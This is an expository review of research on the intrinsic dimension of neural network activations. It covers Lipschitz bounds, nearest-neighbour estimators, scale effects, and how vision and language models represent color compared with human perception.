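$$d(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\ln \mu(B(x,r))}{\ln r}$$

On an evenly filled sheet, halving the radius r quarters the probability μ, so μ is proportional to r² and the limit is 2. TwoNN, Levina–Bickel and Gride all estimate this limit. Under their assumptions, the estimates approach it as the sample grows and the neighborhoods shrink to zero radius.

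A map f is Lipschitz if it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor L:

$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y$$

Doubling every number is Lipschitz with L = 2, but taking square roots is not Lipschitz, because it stretches the distance between 0 and a small number by a factor that grows without limit as the number shrinks. For example, it maps 0 and 0.0001 to 0 and 0.01, which are 100 times as far apart.

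A Lipschitz layer cannot increase the dimension of the data, because it stretches distances by at most a constant factor L. Suppose the layer sends x to y, and the data around x have dimension 2. A small ball of radius ρ around x then has a probability of about cρ² for some constant c. The layer sends everything in that ball to within Lρ of y, so the ball of radius r = Lρ around y has a probability of at least about (c/L²)r². If the output had dimension 3, the probability near y would shrink like r³ and fall below this minimum for small enough r. The output therefore has dimension at most 2. A larger L lowers the constant in front of r² but doesn't change the exponent.

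A layer can lower the dimension, for example by setting one coordinate to zero. The dimension stays the same if the reverse map is also Lipschitz, but this isn't guaranteed for most networks. Schulte and Rügamer prove the same result for the Hausdorff dimension, which depends on how many small pieces it takes to cover a set. A d-dimensional set typically needs about (1/ε)ᵈ pieces of size ε, and a map with Lipschitz constant L turns them into the same number of pieces of size at most Lε.

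A map that is only continuous can raise the dimension. A space-filling curve, for example, maps a line segment continuously onto a square. Two points ε apart on the segment can land about √ε apart in the square, so no fixed L works. Schulte and Rügamer's general rule is that if a map turns a small distance ε into at most a fixed multiple of ε^α, it can multiply the dimension by at most 1/α. For the space-filling curve, α is 1/2 and the dimension doubles.

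The standard parts of a network are Lipschitz, meaning that each stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. These parts include weighted sums, convolutions, ReLU (which never increases a distance), pooling, residual additions, softmax and the usual normalization layers. A chain of such parts is also Lipschitz, because their factors multiply, so the dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next.

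Self-attention brings information from other tokens into a token's activations. In its standard form, no single L works for every input, but one does exist for any bounded set of inputs. Schulte and Rügamer therefore restrict the theorem to such sets. This restriction matters little in practice, because pixel values and token embeddings are bounded.

Discontinuous operations, such as rounding or gating that keeps only the k largest values, are another exception. Even these do not easily raise the dimension. If a layer chooses among finitely many options and is Lipschitz wherever the choice stays the same, its output is a finite union of sets, none of which has a higher dimension than the input.

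Some published measurements seem to conflict with the theorem, such as the finding by Recanatesi and colleagues that ReLU on its own raises the estimates. ReLU cannot have added dimensions, because it never increases the distance between two points. But it can shrink some distances more than others, which changes the distance ratios that estimators use.

The argument has a gap for transformers. The theorem applies to the complete outputs of consecutive layers, but studies of transformers often keep only the activations of a single token, which also depend on the other tokens in the previous layer. In vision transformers, Schulte and Rügamer kept only an extra token that gathers information about the whole image. At the input, this token is identical for every image, so its activations form a single point, which has dimension zero. After attention, they vary with the image, so their true dimension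 rises. The theorem guarantees only that it cannot exceed the dimension of the images. Valeriani and colleagues used averages over all tokens, which have the same problem. The contradiction is clearest for convolutional networks, as long as researchers compare complete layers.

### One class at a time

The data may not lie on a single manifold. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence from Brown and colleagues that images of different classes lie on separate manifolds, possibly of different dimensions. An estimate pooled across classes would then mix those dimensions, and a change in the mixture might make the estimate rise even if no manifold's dimension had increased.

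The theorem still holds in this case. Pointwise dimension depends only on a point's immediate surroundings, so the proof applies to each manifold separately. The Hausdorff dimension of a finite union is the largest dimension among its members, and a Lipschitz map cannot raise that dimension either.

Schulte and Rügamer tested whether mixing classes explains the estimates by running TwoNN on one ImageNet category at a time in ResNet-34, a convolutional network. They used the seven largest categories, with 500 images each. The estimates still rose through the layers, and other convolutional networks gave similar results, so mixing classes does not produce the rise.

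### Why text gives zero

For language models, Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension is exactly zero in every layer, because a layer can reach only a countable set of points, meaning a set whose members can be numbered one by one. A model's vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many prompts of any given length, and one can number them all by starting with the one-token prompts, then the two-token prompts, and so on. A deterministic model produces one list of activations for each position in each prompt, so the points a layer can reach can be numbered too.

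Every countable set has Hausdorff dimension zero. The pointwise dimension is also zero. The activations for a prompt with probability c > 0 sit at one point, so any ball of radius r around that point has probability μ of at least c. As r shrinks to zero, ln μ stays at or above ln c while ln r goes to minus infinity, so the ratio ln μ / ln r goes to zero.

This proof doesn't use the Lipschitz condition, so it also covers single tokens and discontinuous layers. But it relies heavily on the limit as distance goes to zero. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and a sample of 10,000 contains no information about distances far smaller than the spacing between its points. Similarly, fractions are countable and so have dimension zero, but they lie everywhere along the number line, and TwoNN would return about 1 for a random sample of finely spaced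 fractions, which is the more useful answer for most purposes.

An image file is also a finite list of whole numbers, so taken literally, the same proof would apply to photographs. Schulte and Rügamer reject this extension on conceptual grounds. Light varies continuously, and the values are whole numbers only because of how computers record and store it. One can also blend smoothly from one image to another, whereas there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". The continuous manifold is an idealization that image files approximate, but Schulte and Rügamer see nothing continuous for text to approximate.

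Their distinction concerns what the numbers represent, and some models fall on both sides of it. The iGPT models from the previous section read photographs as sequences of pixels, each with one of 512 colors. The zero-dimension result applies to them exactly, even though the scenes in the photographs vary continuously.

Mabrok assumes instead that each layer's activations lie on a smooth manifold of low dimension, even though the tokens are discrete. The two positions are compatible, because a countable set can lie on a smooth manifold, as the fractions lie on a line. But a smooth curve can pass through any finite sample of points, so Mabrok needs evidence that one particular manifold suits the data. Part of this evidence is the low estimates from TwoNN and Levina–Bickel, but Schulte and Rügamer deny that such estimates reveal the manifold's dimension.

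### What moves the estimates

The rise is too consistent across networks to be an accident, so Schulte and Rügamer looked for its cause. They gave 10,000 Wikitext prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and measured how far each last-token activation lay from its neighbors. In the early layers, the distances to near neighbors and to farther ones, up to the 64th, grew by similar amounts. This pushed the ratios between these distances toward one, and nearest-neighbor estimators give high dimensions when the ratios are close to one. In later layers, the farther distances grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

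Suppose the 32nd neighbor is typically 1.0 away and the 64th is 1.2 away. Gride's large-neighborhood approximation then gives a dimension of ln 2 / ln(1.2/1.0), or about 3.8. If a layer adds 4 to both distances, they become 5.0 and 5.2, and the estimate rises to 17.7. If the layer instead multiplies both distances by 5, they become 5.0 and 6.0, and the estimate stays at 3.8.

Schulte and Rügamer tested several possible causes:

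- **Width.** Neighbors tend to look equally far apart in spaces with many axes, but the three language models have 4,096 units in every layer, so width cannot explain a change between layers. In convolutional networks, the width and the estimates follow different curves.
- **Direction.** If different prompts' activations turned toward right angles to one another, the distances between them would grow. The average cosine similarity stayed nearly constant, however, at around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. (They left out the last layer, where a final normalization changes the activations drastically.)
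- **Length.** The activations of the language models grew longer from layer to layer, much as the neighbor distances did. Schulte and Rügamer consider this expansion a likely driver, and suggest that a model has to move prompts apart in order to predict a different next word for each.

The length of the activations cannot fully explain the estimates, because a uniform expansion multiplies every distance by the same factor and leaves every estimate unchanged. In convolutional networks, the activations mostly get shorter with depth, which Schulte and Rügamer attribute to narrowing layers, but the estimates both rise and fall. The estimates depend on whether a layer expands some directions more than others.

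Schulte and Rügamer computed the entropy of the eigenvalue spectrum, which is high when many axes share the variance and low when a few axes hold most of it. Across the layers, the entropy closely tracked the dimension estimates in the language models, vision transformers and convolutional networks. Entropy can rise without violating the theorem, because stretching a direction with little variance makes the shares more equal. They therefore propose reading the usual profiles of dimension across layers as descriptions of how variance spreads over straight axes.

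The resemblance is striking, but they don't derive one quantity from the other. The result is also in some tension with Ansuini and colleagues, who found no rise and fall in convolutional networks when they used linear methods such as PCA. Both results could be right, because a PCA count with a threshold ignores the small eigenvalues, while entropy includes them.

In principle, entropy and intrinsic dimension can differ widely. The rippled hue loop described earlier, with sines and cosines up to 10θ, spreads its variance evenly over 20 axes, but TwoNN would give about 1 for a dense random sample of hues. With only a few hues, most pairs would be almost equally far apart, and the estimate would rise. Sparse sampling may therefore partly explain why the two curves look alike.

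Underestimation doesn't seem to cause the rise. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, accept Schulte and Rügamer's distinction between an estimator's behavior and the true dimension. For each candidate dimension, their method simulates as many points from a ball as there are in the data, then picks the dimension whose neighbor distances and angles best match the data. Much of the bias cancels because the simulated and real samples are equally small. In four pretrained convolutional networks, the calibrated estimates still rose and fell.

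The height of the peak is much less certain than its existence. Huang and colleagues ran two versions of the method, one of which required the average angle between neighbors to match the simulation. At the peak, this stricter version gave estimates 100 to 214 dimensions lower. Activations that vary a lot in overall size can cause such a gap. In a simulation with that property and a true dimension of 70, a strict version gave 22.8 and its looser counterpart gave 66.7.

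### Dimension at a scale

One can accept the theorem and still defend the estimates as descriptions of the data at the distances that actually separate neighbors, rather than in the limit as distance goes to zero. Recanatesi and colleagues compare the data to a sheet of paper, which has three dimensions at the scale of its molecules and two at the scale of someone writing on it. Ansuini and colleagues also wrote that the intrinsic dimension of real data always depends on the scale of the analysis. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published their paper, agreed and suggested that the "real" dimension of natural images is presumably infinite.

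Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) had already noted in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* that the dimension of a smooth manifold cannot rise with depth. They attributed the apparent rise to estimating dimension from a limited set of points. They observed that a manifold looks one-dimensional if one of its coordinates is multiplied by a large factor, and that a network that undoes this stretching raises the estimate.

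If 100 points are scattered at random in a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide, a point's nearest neighbor is typically about 0.005 away, or five times the width of the strip. The short side hardly affects the distances, so TwoNN estimates a dimension of a little over 1. If a layer then multiplies the short side by 1,000, the points fill a square, their nearest neighbors are about 0.05 away and can lie in any direction, and TwoNN gives about 2. The layer is Lipschitz with L = 1,000, and the true dimension is 2 before and after. With 100,000 points in the original strip, the typical spacing would be a tenth of its width, and TwoNN would have given about 2 even before the layer stretched it.

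A layer can also lower the estimate without merging any two points. If it shrinks one side of a square a thousandfold, the estimate falls from 2 to 1, but the next layer could restore the square. A fall in the estimates near a network's output is therefore consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't prove that the network has discarded anything.

Cagnetta and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on artificial data, generated by replacing each class label with a few features, each feature with simpler ones, and so on. The estimated dimension fell steadily with depth. They attribute the lack of a rise to these data having no noisy or irrelevant directions. The result is consistent with that explanation, but they did not add such directions to see whether a rise would appear.

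Scale also matters because noise can inflate an estimate more as the sample grows. *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates from Molecular Dynamics* (2026) describes a test with points from a five-dimensional cube, with slight random noise in all 100 coordinates. At one noise level, the TwoNN estimate reached 9.5 with 100,000 points. A fit that allowed for noise came within a few percent of the true dimension, 5, but only when the sample included distances that were well above the noise and still small compared with the cube.

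A finite-scale dimension is meaningful only if the estimate levels off over some range of scales. *A scale-based approach to finding effective dimensionality in manifold learning* (2007) proposes reporting the whole curve of dimension against scale instead of one number. Doimo notes that local estimators usually set the scale only implicitly, through a fixed number of neighbors. Cheng and colleagues looked for a range where the estimate levels off in language models, and found that halving or doubling the number of neighbors within it changed the estimates only slightly (*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, 2024). This makes their profiles more credible than ones from a single arbitrary scale.

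Even a careful profile doesn't measure every layer at the same distance scale. Cheng and colleagues used the same number of neighbors in every layer, but the 32nd neighbor may be several times farther away in a late layer than in an early one. Fixing the distance instead would not help much, because a layer can rescale all its distances by multiplying its activations by a constant. A profile therefore compares how the same inputs are arranged at different depths, with the scale at each depth set by the spacing of the points in that layer.

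### Three dimensions of color, at what scale?

The same point about scale seems to apply to people, although neither Schulte and Rügamer nor Cagnetta and colleagues discuss human perception. A just noticeable difference (JND) has a finite size, so a person can tell apart only finitely many colors. If each counts as one point, human color space is a finite set and has dimension zero in the strict sense, like the prompts of a language model. Calling it three-dimensional is a claim about how colors are arranged at scales of one JND and above.

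Even the matching dimension depends on the size of a JND, since a match means only that the observer sees no difference. If someone's L and M cones had almost identical sensitivities, three cone values would still describe each light, and a perfectly precise observer with those cones would need three primaries. But if the L and M signals never differed by more than one JND, this person would accept matches made with two primaries and would test as a dichromat. Their color space would be a slab too thin for them to detect its thickness, just as 100 points could not reveal the width of the strip.

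Color space has three dimensions for most people, and this figure is more secure than a typical estimate for a network. The three classes of cone limit the colors of uniform patches under fixed conditions to at most three dimensions, however fine the measurement. Lightness, red-green and yellow-blue differences also each span many just-noticeable differences (JNDs), so all three dimensions can be detected over a wide range of scales. Judged similarity is curved enough to require extra Euclidean dimensions only when color differences are large.

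A network has no JND in the ordinary sense. It normally gives identical activations for identical inputs, so any difference between its activations is detectable in principle, and the experimenter has to choose a scale. One possible basis is Mabrok's distance, under which two activations are close if they lead to nearly the same next-token probabilities. The smallest change that appreciably affects those probabilities would be a rough counterpart of a JND. Without such a scale, a comparison can at least use patches several human JNDs apart for both the person and the network, so that neither count depends on differences the person cannot see.

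### Which readings of a layer profile survive

A convolutional network can remove dimensions from its representation manifold but cannot add them, so estimates that first rise and then fall can't be taken literally. Because the estimates rise when the true dimension does not, they can't be trusted to show a real fall either.

A rise in the estimate from one layer to another still supports a weaker conclusion, that the differences between an input and its neighbors have become more evenly spread over many directions, at the spacing of that sample. This could matter for the network's task. In the strip example, stretching the short side makes it easier for later layers to use, because they can pick it up with smaller weights. Recanatesi and colleagues' idea that early layers generate features could be restated as the idea that early layers amplify differences already present in the image.

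The theorem concerns what happens between layers, so it largely doesn't affect comparisons within one layer. Baroni and colleagues found that nested sentences give higher estimates than sentences joined by "and", and this still reflects a real difference in how the activations are arranged. The link between a low estimate in the last hidden layer and better classification also remains, because a correlation with accuracy doesn't depend on what the estimate measures.

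Part of the gap between the estimates and the width remains. Huang and colleagues' calibrated estimates varied so much that a few tens of dimensions is probably too low for the peak layers, but even a few hundred would be a small fraction of a convolutional layer's width. For text, the gap holds only at the scale of the sample.

Schulte and Rügamer propose a minimum test for any new estimator: its estimates should never increase across the layers of a Lipschitz network. This is the right test for an estimator of the manifold's true dimension but not for a measure of finite-scale structure, because a measure that passed would have to give the same number for the strip and the square.

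## How many dimensions does color have inside a network?

An ordinary image file stores the color of each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue (RGB). If all the pixels have the same color, the network's activations depend only on those three numbers. Standard network layers cannot increase intrinsic dimension, so the activations for a set of these uniform patches have an intrinsic dimension of at most three in every layer.

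Finding three dimensions would be weak evidence of human-like color vision. A wide layer with random weights would normally give three as well, because it rarely maps different colors to the same point. The count would show only that the network had preserved all three independent ways colors can differ.

A count below three is more informative because it shows that the layer has discarded some information about color. If a layer passed on only a fixed weighted sum of the red, green and blue values, it would reduce every patch to a shade of grey, and the intrinsic dimension would fall to one. If it passed on only the ratios between the three values, it would lose lightness and keep two dimensions.

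The embedding dimension is not limited to three. If six units output R, G, B, R², G² and B², three numbers still determine a patch's position, but the points need six straight axes, much like the ordinary and folded axes in Chang and Carroll's map of human ratings. The distances between colors can also follow almost any pattern.

The maximum dimension of the representation depends on what varies across the images. If only hue varies, the maximum is one. For images of a sphere with fixed shape and lighting, it is three, because only the sphere's color varies. If an object and its background vary in color independently, it is six.

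Color words have no similar three-dimensional limit. A language model receives "dull teal" as text, without RGB values, and its activations can also reflect how the words are spelled, how common they are and what else people use them for. In a typical sample of a few thousand color names, the activations can vary along far more than three dimensions.

### A simulated eye and brain

Kotani and Ng (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision*, started from full spectra because RGB values would have limited the input to three dimensions. They simulated an eye and the part of the brain that interprets its signals, then tested whether the correct number of color dimensions would emerge from learning. Most models of the visual brain assume three.

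The simulated eye received images from a set of 900 everyday scenes, with 31 spectral measurements per pixel. It had 256 × 256 randomly arranged cones, about 63% L, 32% M and 5% S. Each cone reduced the light reaching it to a single number. Neighboring cells then partly cancelled one another's signals, and small random eye movements kept shifting the image. The simulated brain received only the resulting stream of signals, with no information about any cone's type or position.

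Its task was to predict the next signals from the current ones. If Oₜ stands for the signals at time t, the prediction for a moment later is

$$\hat O_{t+dt}=\Psi(\Omega(\Phi(O_t)))$$

The decoder Φ turns the signals into an internal picture, Ω shifts the picture by the estimated eye movement, and Ψ turns the shifted picture back into signals. Learning adjusts all three to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and the actual signals.

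Each pixel of the internal picture has a long list of numbers for its color, so nothing limits color to three dimensions in advance. Each cone also has a learned list that represents its type. The decoder multiplies a cone's signal by that cone's list, and a small convolutional network fills in the colors between cones. To predict a cone's next response, the model multiplies the cone's list by the list of the pixel now in front of it, entry by entry, and adds up the products.

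Eye movements make it possible to learn the cone types. When the eye drifts, a spot of red light may move from an L cone to an M cone, which responds to it more weakly. Predicting the weaker response requires information about the spot's color and about which cone is which type. If all the cones were alike, the spot's brightness would be enough to predict the response.

Kotani and Ng then measured the model's matching dimension, as one would for a person. Their program presents two patches at random places on the retina and gets back a single number, the difference between the two internal colors. For a test light t and primaries p₁, …, p_K, it adjusts the strengths α₁, …, α_K to make this difference as small as possible:

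$$E=\left\lVert \Phi\Big(\Upsilon\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i^{+}p_i\Big)\Big)-\Phi\Big(\Upsilon\Big(t+\sum_i(-\alpha_i)^{+}p_i\Big)\Big)\right\rVert^2$$

Here Υ is the simulated eye, and α⁺ equals α when α is positive and zero otherwise. A primary with a negative strength therefore joins the test light, as in human experiments. The test lights are 100 single wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometers. The program first tries many single primaries, for example 500. If none of them can match every test light, it tries pairs, then sets of three, and stops when one set can.

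The difference between identical patches isn't exactly zero, because the cones are arranged differently in each part of the retina. Kotani and Ng therefore measured the difference between identical patches in different places and used it to set the tolerance for a match, which works like a just-noticeable difference.

In Kotani and Ng's model, color vision had as many dimensions as the eye had types of cone, from one to four. With three types, it had one dimension after 700 learning steps and two after 1,200, and it settled on three much later. It reached three in every run, even when Kotani and Ng changed the proportions of the cones or the random starting values. The model's color matches closely resembled those that people made in a 1955 experiment with the same primaries.

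Having three types of cone was not enough on its own. The test gave a dimension of one when Kotani and Ng removed the learning and used the raw cone responses as the internal colors, and again when they kept the learning but removed the network that fills in colors between cones. The tolerance probably explains these low counts. Without the filling in, identical patches in different places produce very different internal colors, so the tolerance becomes large enough for a single primary to pass.

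Kotani and Ng also simulated a 2009 experiment in which Mancuso and colleagues used gene therapy to add a pigment to the eyes of adult squirrel monkeys that had two types of cone. They took a trained model with only M and S cones and turned about 60% of the M cones into L cones. At first, the internal colors still ranged only from blue to yellow. After further learning, the model needed three primaries. The result was the same when the altered cones contained a mixture of the two pigments, because a mixed cone's response is a weighted sum of L and M responses.

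Adding a fourth cone type to a model with three gave less uniform results. With a cone like one found in pigeons, most sensitive at 506 nanometers, four dimensions emerged from ordinary scenes. Kotani and Ng also tried a cone like the extra one some women have, most sensitive at 545 nanometers, between the M cone at 530 and the L cone at 560. With this cone, four dimensions emerged only after they added 100 artificial patches in which all four cone signals could take any value, and more realistic four-dimensional colors were not enough. If the simulation is right, a lack of suitable colors in everyday scenes could help explain why so few women with four cone types behave as tetrachromats.

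Kotani and Ng showed that a system can work out the number of color dimensions from the eye's signals alone. Brains may not do it this way, and Kotani and Ng built in much of the solution's structure, such as separate adjustable values for each cone's type and position. Their count is a matching dimension, so it is directly comparable to the three that color matching gives for most people.

### Distances around the hue loop

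Savietto and colleagues varied only hue, so the colors had to form a closed path of at most one dimension in the vision-language models they studied. That path could have collapsed or crossed itself, so the orderly loop they found is a real finding, but the distances around it are more informative than its dimension.

For each of 100 hues, the researchers averaged a model's activations over images containing that hue, subtracted the overall average and rescaled the result to length 1. They then computed the cosine similarity between every pair of hues. The three models' similarity tables correlated at 0.93 to 0.98, so their geometries for hue were nearly the same.

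Savietto and colleagues suggest that the greens bunch together because they share a name. But they spaced the hues evenly on the HSV wheel, a simple rearrangement of RGB in which equal steps don't look equally large to people. A wide stretch of that wheel looks green to people, so the bunching may partly match human perception. Testing this would require asking people to judge how similar the same 100 hues look.

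The similarities also affect how the models behave. For 60 photographs, the researchers removed the component of the models' activations along one color's direction and added an equal amount along another's. The models then named the new color in 85% to 96% of cases. In another test, the models had to pick the labeled square closest in color to a target. Their confidence correlated at 0.78 to 0.84 with how clearly one square stood out when closeness was measured by cosine similarity, and at 0.60 to 0.66 when it was measured by distance on the HSV wheel.

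One detail suggests that the loop isn't flat. As two hues moved apart, their similarity fell to a minimum somewhere beyond 90° and then rose again. On a flat circle of evenly spaced hues, it would keep falling until the hues were opposite each other. A rippled loop can produce the rise. If the loop combines the sines and cosines of θ and 2θ, with half as much variance in the second pair, the similarity of two hues an angle Δ apart is

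$$s(\Delta)=\frac{\cos\Delta+\tfrac12\cos 2\Delta}{1.5}$$

This falls from 1 at 0° to −0.5 at 120°, then rises to −0.33 at 180°. In straight-line distance, opposite hues are closer together than hues 120° apart.

Distances along such a loop can remain orderly even when the straight-line distances don't. Modell and colleagues explain how. They treat a feature such as hue as a set of values with a distance d between them, and suppose that each value corresponds to one point on the manifold, with no sudden jumps. They also suppose that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the activations depends only on d:

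$$\text{cosine similarity}=g(d^2),\qquad g'(0)<0$$

For activations of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2(1 − g(d²)), which is close to −2g′(0)d² when d is small. Every small step of size d in the feature therefore becomes a step of about √(−2g′(0))·d in activation space. Adding up the steps along a path gives their theorem:

$$\text{length on the manifold}=\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\times\text{length in the feature}$$

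In the rippled example, s(Δ) is close to 1 − Δ² for small angles in radians, so g′(0) is −1. Every distance along the loop is therefore √2 times the hue angle, and opposite hues are again the farthest apart.

Color names fit this account only loosely. Modell and colleagues estimated distances between color names along the loop by linking neighboring points, then compared them with distances on the hue wheel. They call the match "weakly plausible", whereas the corresponding distances for dates of the year correlated at 0.97. They did not test how many dimensions color names have in total, because they had removed names of low-saturation and very bright colors and kept only the first few principal components.

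A poor match may also mean that the hue wheel is the wrong comparison. For GPT-2's representations of years, the theory failed with ordinary calendar distances but fitted very well on a logarithmic scale that spread out recent years. For color, one could use JNDs as the distance d. If one JND in any direction lowered the cosine similarity by the same amount, distances along the manifold would be proportional to Rosenthal's measure of similarity. Colors equally similar to a reference color would then form the same kind of ellipse as human discrimination thresholds.

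### Comparisons with people

Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, looked for such ellipses in 50 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other systems to use. They drew a region around each reference color containing the colors that people can hardly tell from it, according to the standard color-difference formula CIEDE2000. They sampled 250 colors inside the region and 250 outside it, all at the same luminance. For each encoder, they then selected the 250 colors whose activations were most similar to those of the reference color. The score was the number of sampled colors that were both inside the human region and selected, divided by the number that were at least one of these.

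A perfect match would score 1, and the best encoder scored about 0.22. Ehab and colleagues conclude that alignment with human thresholds is weak, but the score is suspiciously low. If an encoder picked 250 of the 500 colors at random, about 125 would fall inside the human region and 375 would be in at least one of the two sets, for a score of 0.33. A score of 0.22 means only about 90 of the 250 selected colors were inside the human region. Even an encoder that ranked colors by closeness to the reference should beat chance. Either the encoders order nearby colors in a very strange way or the calculation differed from its description, so the scores are a poor guide to how far the networks are from human vision.

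The maps of similarity around each color are easier to interpret. Similarity fell faster in some directions than in others, and these directions often partly matched the human ellipses. The match was clearest in networks such as DINOv2, which learn from images without labels. Larger and newer networks were not consistently better, and VGG16, an old image classifier, was competitive with much larger transformers.

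Thresholds involve only tiny differences, whereas Wickramanayaka and Oizumi studied the whole layout of color space. According to Ehab and colleagues, the two compared 16 networks with human similarity judgments of 93 colors and found a fine-grained match only in CLIP models, which learn to pair images with captions.

Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, report that Wickramanayaka and Oizumi used representational similarity analysis (RSA) and Gromov–Wasserstein alignment. RSA pairs each color in the network with the same color in the human data, then correlates the dissimilarities between colors in the two sets. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment does not use the color labels. It searches for the pairing that best preserves all the distances between colors, and one can then check how often it pairs a color with itself. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural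 correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) applies both methods to the color similarities of people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The second method is stricter because it has to recover each color's identity from distances alone. Suppose a person and a network both arrange 12 hues in the same evenly spaced circle. RSA gives a correlation of 1. But rotating one circle by any number of steps preserves all the distances, so the second method cannot determine which hue is red. It can identify colors only if the distances are irregular in the same way for both.

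Igali and Shamoi's study used color names as the human reference. COLIBRI, a model fitted to a survey of 2,496 people, gives each color a degree of membership in 86 overlapping categories. A dark red, for example, may belong partly to "red" and partly to "black". All 86 memberships depend only on hue, saturation and intensity, so this human reference has an intrinsic dimension of at most three, even though it spans far more than three linear dimensions.

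Igali and Shamoi presented 330 Munsell colors to 11 transformers and correlated the differences between the colors' activations with the differences between their COLIBRI memberships. On shaded spheres, the correlation was about 0.67 for two masked autoencoders, which learn to rebuild hidden parts of an image, and 0.58 for the best of the other networks. When they removed the part that ordinary color distance could explain, the correlation fell to about 0.46 for the masked autoencoders and 0.28 for the best of the others. The masked autoencoders therefore matched something about human categories beyond the distances between colors.

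In most of the networks, agreement with COLIBRI was high in early layers and then declined, but in the masked autoencoders it stayed high through to the output. Igali and Shamoi suggest that rebuilding pixels requires a network to preserve color, but they note that the networks also differed in training data, size and other respects.

When shown photographs, the networks differed in which colors they preserved. Igali and Shamoi trained simple classifiers to read the color of the main object and the color of the background from the activations. For networks trained with captions, accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points higher for the object than for the background. For masked autoencoders, the gap was 2 points or less. Uniform patches cannot reveal this difference because each patch has only one color.

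These studies reached different conclusions about which training gives the most human-like colors. CLIP models best matched human similarity judgments, but masked autoencoders matched graded color categories clearly better than CLIP did. Some encoders trained with language ranked highest on discrimination thresholds, while others ranked among the lowest. The studies tested different sets of networks, which may explain part of the disagreement, but they also measured different things. A network could reproduce how people name colors without preserving the same small color differences that people do.

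In *Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia*, Xu (2025) compared 31 vision models with brain scans of 20 people responding to nine colors. The average correlation between the models and the scans was 0.020 when people only looked at the colors and −0.010 when they also judged similarity. Many of the models had a symmetric pattern that Xu attributes to the HSV wheel, and the brain data lacked it. With only nine colors and noisy scans, correlations near zero don't show that the models and people organize color differently.

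### Color in language models

Language models have to learn the relations between colors from text. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) tested six models, one of which also accepts images. The tests used 8,521 everyday descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green", and 21,364 more creative ones in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night". Each description came with a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional color space whose distances roughly match perceived color differences.

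They measured agreement with centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA converts each distance D into a similarity, exp(−D²/2σ²), where σ is the typical distance in that space. It then subtracts averages and compares the two tables of similarities. The score is 1 when the patterns are identical and, in large samples, near zero when they are unrelated.

The scores for color descriptions ranged from about 0 to 0.2. They were highest between the input and the sixth layer, then fell by about 80% toward the output. Descriptions that contained a basic color term such as "red" or "green" peaked at 0.31 to 0.41, while the others stayed below 0.1.

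The early peak may come more from shared words than from knowledge of color. Loyola and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens in a description. At layer 0, before the model has processed anything, this is just an average of the tokens' stored lists. "Light green" and "dark green" have similar averages because they share a word, and their colors are also fairly similar. For descriptions with a basic color term, alignment peaked at layer 0 or 1 in all five text-only models.

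Descriptions of the same colors in different languages agreed better with each other than with CIELAB. Alignment between languages averaged 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0, depending on the model, and 0.29 to 0.56 in the last layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of color language that is partly shared between languages but only weakly related to perception. The between-language and CIELAB scores are not strictly comparable, because smaller samples can give higher values, and the final-layer scores rose when the researchers cut the English descriptions to 122.

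Loyola and colleagues also found that layers with a higher effective rank tended to have better alignment, with a correlation between 0.76 and 0.99 in nearly every combination of model and data set. They suggest that the last layers compress the activations into fewer directions and lose fine color differences as a result. But effective rank and alignment both tend to fall toward the output, so they could correlate across layers without one causing the other.

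A high effective rank doesn't mean that color itself has many dimensions in these models, because the rank reflects every way the descriptions differ, including whether they mention gardens or sharks. CIELAB, by comparison, has only three axes. Loyola and colleagues report how effective rank correlates with alignment, but not the number of dimensions it gives.

The models separated colors despite weak alignment. Using the sixth layer of Mistral-7B, a linear classifier could tell warm colors from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. The classifier needs only one direction that separates the two groups, whereas CKA depends on the distances between all the colors.

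### Equal dimensions and equal distances

A network can have the same number of color dimensions as a person and still arrange colors very differently. Stretching the internal colors of Kotani and Ng's model along one direction would change how similar the colors are to one another but not which lights match, as is also true of human cone values.

A close match in distances also doesn't guarantee the same number of dimensions. Suppose a set of colors has a variance of 10 in lightness, 10 on the red–green axis and 1 on the blue–yellow axis. A network that lost only the blue–yellow differences would still preserve 20/21, or about 95%, of the average squared distance between colors. Its distances would correlate strongly with the human ones, even though it had two dimensions instead of three and gave identical activations to any two colors that differed only on the blue–yellow axis.

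Equal dimension and equal geometry are therefore separate findings, and each needs its own test. The vision-language experiment varied only hue, and the threshold experiment held luminance constant, so neither could have found three dimensions. Igali and Shamoi used colors that varied in hue, saturation and lightness, but they measured how well the networks' distances agree with human categories and didn't count the networks' dimensions.

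## How do people and networks compare outside color?

Human similarity spaces vary widely in their number of dimensions, and often have more than three. Studies have found three to five dimensions for musical timbre, eight for photographs of rocks, and 49 or more for everyday objects. These counts come from different tasks and fitting methods, so they are hard to compare. Using the same procedure for people and networks avoids part of this problem, but their counts can nearly agree even when the dimensions themselves differ.

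### Timbre and smell

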